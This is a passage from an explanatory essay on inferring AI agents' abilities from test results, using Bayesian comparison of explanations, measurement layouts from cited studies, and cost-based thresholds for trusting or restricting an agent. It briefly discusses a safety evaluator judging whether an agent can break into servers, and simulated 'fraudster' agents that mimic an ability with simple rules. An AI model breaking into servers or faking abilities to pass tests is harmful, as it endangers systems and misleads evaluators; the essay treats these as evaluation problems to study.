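The first two altered tasks nearly rule out the shortcut, but the probability of a special capability is still almost one in three. The last test distinguishes a special capability from causal reasoning much better, because a causal reasoner is four times as likely to pass it as an agent with a special capability. If the agent fails that test, a special capability becomes the most likely explanation.

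A failure can have several explanations too. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe early studies that concluded dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container used to move the reward had distracted the dogs. The payment agent might similarly fail without tools only because it can't try a change and see the result. If the evaluator thinks a causal reasoner would pass that test only half the time, the same failure leaves causal reasoning ahead, at 0.54 to 0.41. The evaluator should settle on that pass rate before the test, since it is tempting to adjust it after a disappointing result.

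### How firm the 0.89 is

Multiplying the chances assumes that the tests are independent under each explanation, so that passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. That assumption would be wrong if the evaluator had overlooked a cue that appears in all three altered tasks. In the extreme case, any agent that passes the test it finds hardest also passes the others. The chances of passing all three are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the final probabilities are 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12. A shortcut would be about eighteen times as likely as calculated under independence.

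The result also depends on the assumed chances. Training with tools might teach a model to read logs carefully, which would also help it without tools. If an agent with only the special capability passes the last test half the time, the probability of causal reasoning falls from 0.89 to 0.77. Starting with more doubt has a similar effect. With initial probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the final probability of causal reasoning is 0.72.

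A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive. An agent might try a remembered fix first and reason about causes only if the fix fails. Suppose the evaluator adds this mixture with an initial probability of 0.3 and lowers the others to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose also that an agent using the mixture would have a 0.9 chance of passing the original task and chances of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.7 of passing the altered ones. If the agent passes all four tasks, the mixture has a probability of 0.50 and pure causal reasoning 0.44.

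The agent then almost certainly can reason about causes, but the claim is that this reasoning explains its ordinary repairs, and that is still uncertain. Altered tasks are a good way to learn what an agent does when its routine fails. To find out what it does the rest of the time, the evaluator could return to the case where "connection refused" appears with a correct port setting.

### Inferring abilities from many tasks

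Four tests are enough to illustrate the method, but real evaluations often include thousands of tasks that make several demands at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts for this situation. A layout is a statistical model that relates a task's demands and an agent's abilities to the agent's chance of success. The evaluator labels the demands, chooses the formulas for that relationship, and infers the agent's abilities from its results.

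A simple layout for the payment agent could be

P(success) = σ(tool skill − tool demand) × σ(causal ability − causal demand)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and a factor equals 1 if the task doesn't make that demand. Multiplying the factors means that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose routine repairs have a tool demand of 1 and no causal demand, while the changed edit tool adds a causal demand of 2. The version without tools keeps only the causal demand.

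| Agent (invented values) | Routine repair | Changed edit tool | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool skill 3, causal ability 1 | 88% | 24% | 27% |
| Tool skill 3, causal ability 4 | 88% | 78% | 88% |

The agents do equally well on routine repairs, but the other two scores show that their causal abilities differ. With real data, the evaluator gets a range of plausible values for each ability and can use it to predict success on new tasks.

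Burden and colleagues checked the method with a blind trial. One team created 30 simulated agents with known abilities, and the other tried to infer those abilities from the agents' scores on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It failed to spot "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with simple rules such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also underrated an agent that could track hidden objects only in tasks with cups, because the layout didn't include task type.

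A layout can therefore test only the rival explanations that the evaluator builds into it. If the payment layout has no term for the phrase "connection refused", successes that depend on the phrase may be mistaken for causal ability. The evaluator can add such a term, as Burden and colleagues did for agents that preferred turning left or right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that rates how unusual each task is, partly to detect successes that come from memory.

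In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied a layout to six language models and about 19,500 test items. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the six models, labelled the items' demands. In a check on 20 simulated agents, the correlation between true and estimated values was at least 0.76 for every ability. But the simulation and the analysis used the same assumptions, so the check doesn't show that real models fit them.

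Their results also show that abilities are hard to measure separately when tasks usually require them together. Action planning played a part in 94% of the items and instrumental reasoning in 92%, so most items required both, and the estimates for these abilities were hard to separate from those for others. To distinguish tool skill from causal reasoning, an evaluator needs many tasks that require one without the other.

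Predictions on new tasks provide a further check. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used layouts for agents in social situations with partly conflicting interests. For some agents, every model tested predicted scores less accurately than a simple baseline, so the paper shows ability profiles only for agents whose layouts predicted reasonably well.

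### How the costs of error set the standard

A probability of 0.89 may or may not be enough to accept the claim. Philosophers of science such as Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas have argued that the answer depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stricter standard produces fewer false positives (accepting a false claim) but more false negatives (rejecting a true one). If only these two costs matter, an evaluator should act on a claim when its probability exceeds

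cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Suppose wrongly trusting the payment agent overnight would cost the shop 20 times as much as needlessly paying an engineer. The threshold for trusting the agent is then 20/21, or about 0.95, so 0.89 isn't enough. For a safety evaluator who suspects that an agent can break into servers, the worse error is underestimating the agent. If missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless agent, the threshold for restricting an agent is 1/51, or about 0.02.

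The safety evaluator and the shop's owner also need to establish different things. The evaluator can act on the agent's ability to break in, however it does so, because a remembered attack opens a server just as well as one the agent worked out. The owner needs the agent to fix new faults reliably. If these are the same kinds of fault as the tested ones, a pass rate from a representative sample is enough. For other kinds, the owner has to know how the agent passed, because the same record could come from remembered fixes, which suggest it will fail, or from causal reasoning, which suggests it will succeed.

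These thresholds are only as good as the estimates of harm behind them, and people who agree on the principle can still disagree about how much evidence to require. The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed protecting an entire order of animals if at least one species in it shows one credible sign of sentience. One critic thought this required too little evidence, and another thought it required too much when several weak signs agree.

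Safety evaluators also make forecasts, which is a good reason not to ignore the mechanism in safety work. If an agent only remembers published attacks, fixing the known flaws removes much of the danger. If it can work out new attacks, software that nobody has tested is also at risk, and a better scaffold might extend what the agent can do. An overall score is a poor guide to which new tasks a system will manage, as Prunty and colleagues point out. Zhou and colleagues predicted success on individual tasks better with labelled demands than with methods that lacked such labels, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

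The objection affects how broad a restriction on a dangerous agent should be and when it can end, but it doesn't justify waiting for an explanation before restricting the agent. Someone who wants to lift the restriction because the agent "only remembers" is making a claim about the mechanism. Given the costs above, the evidence for that claim has to be strong enough to bring the probability of a wider ability below 2%.
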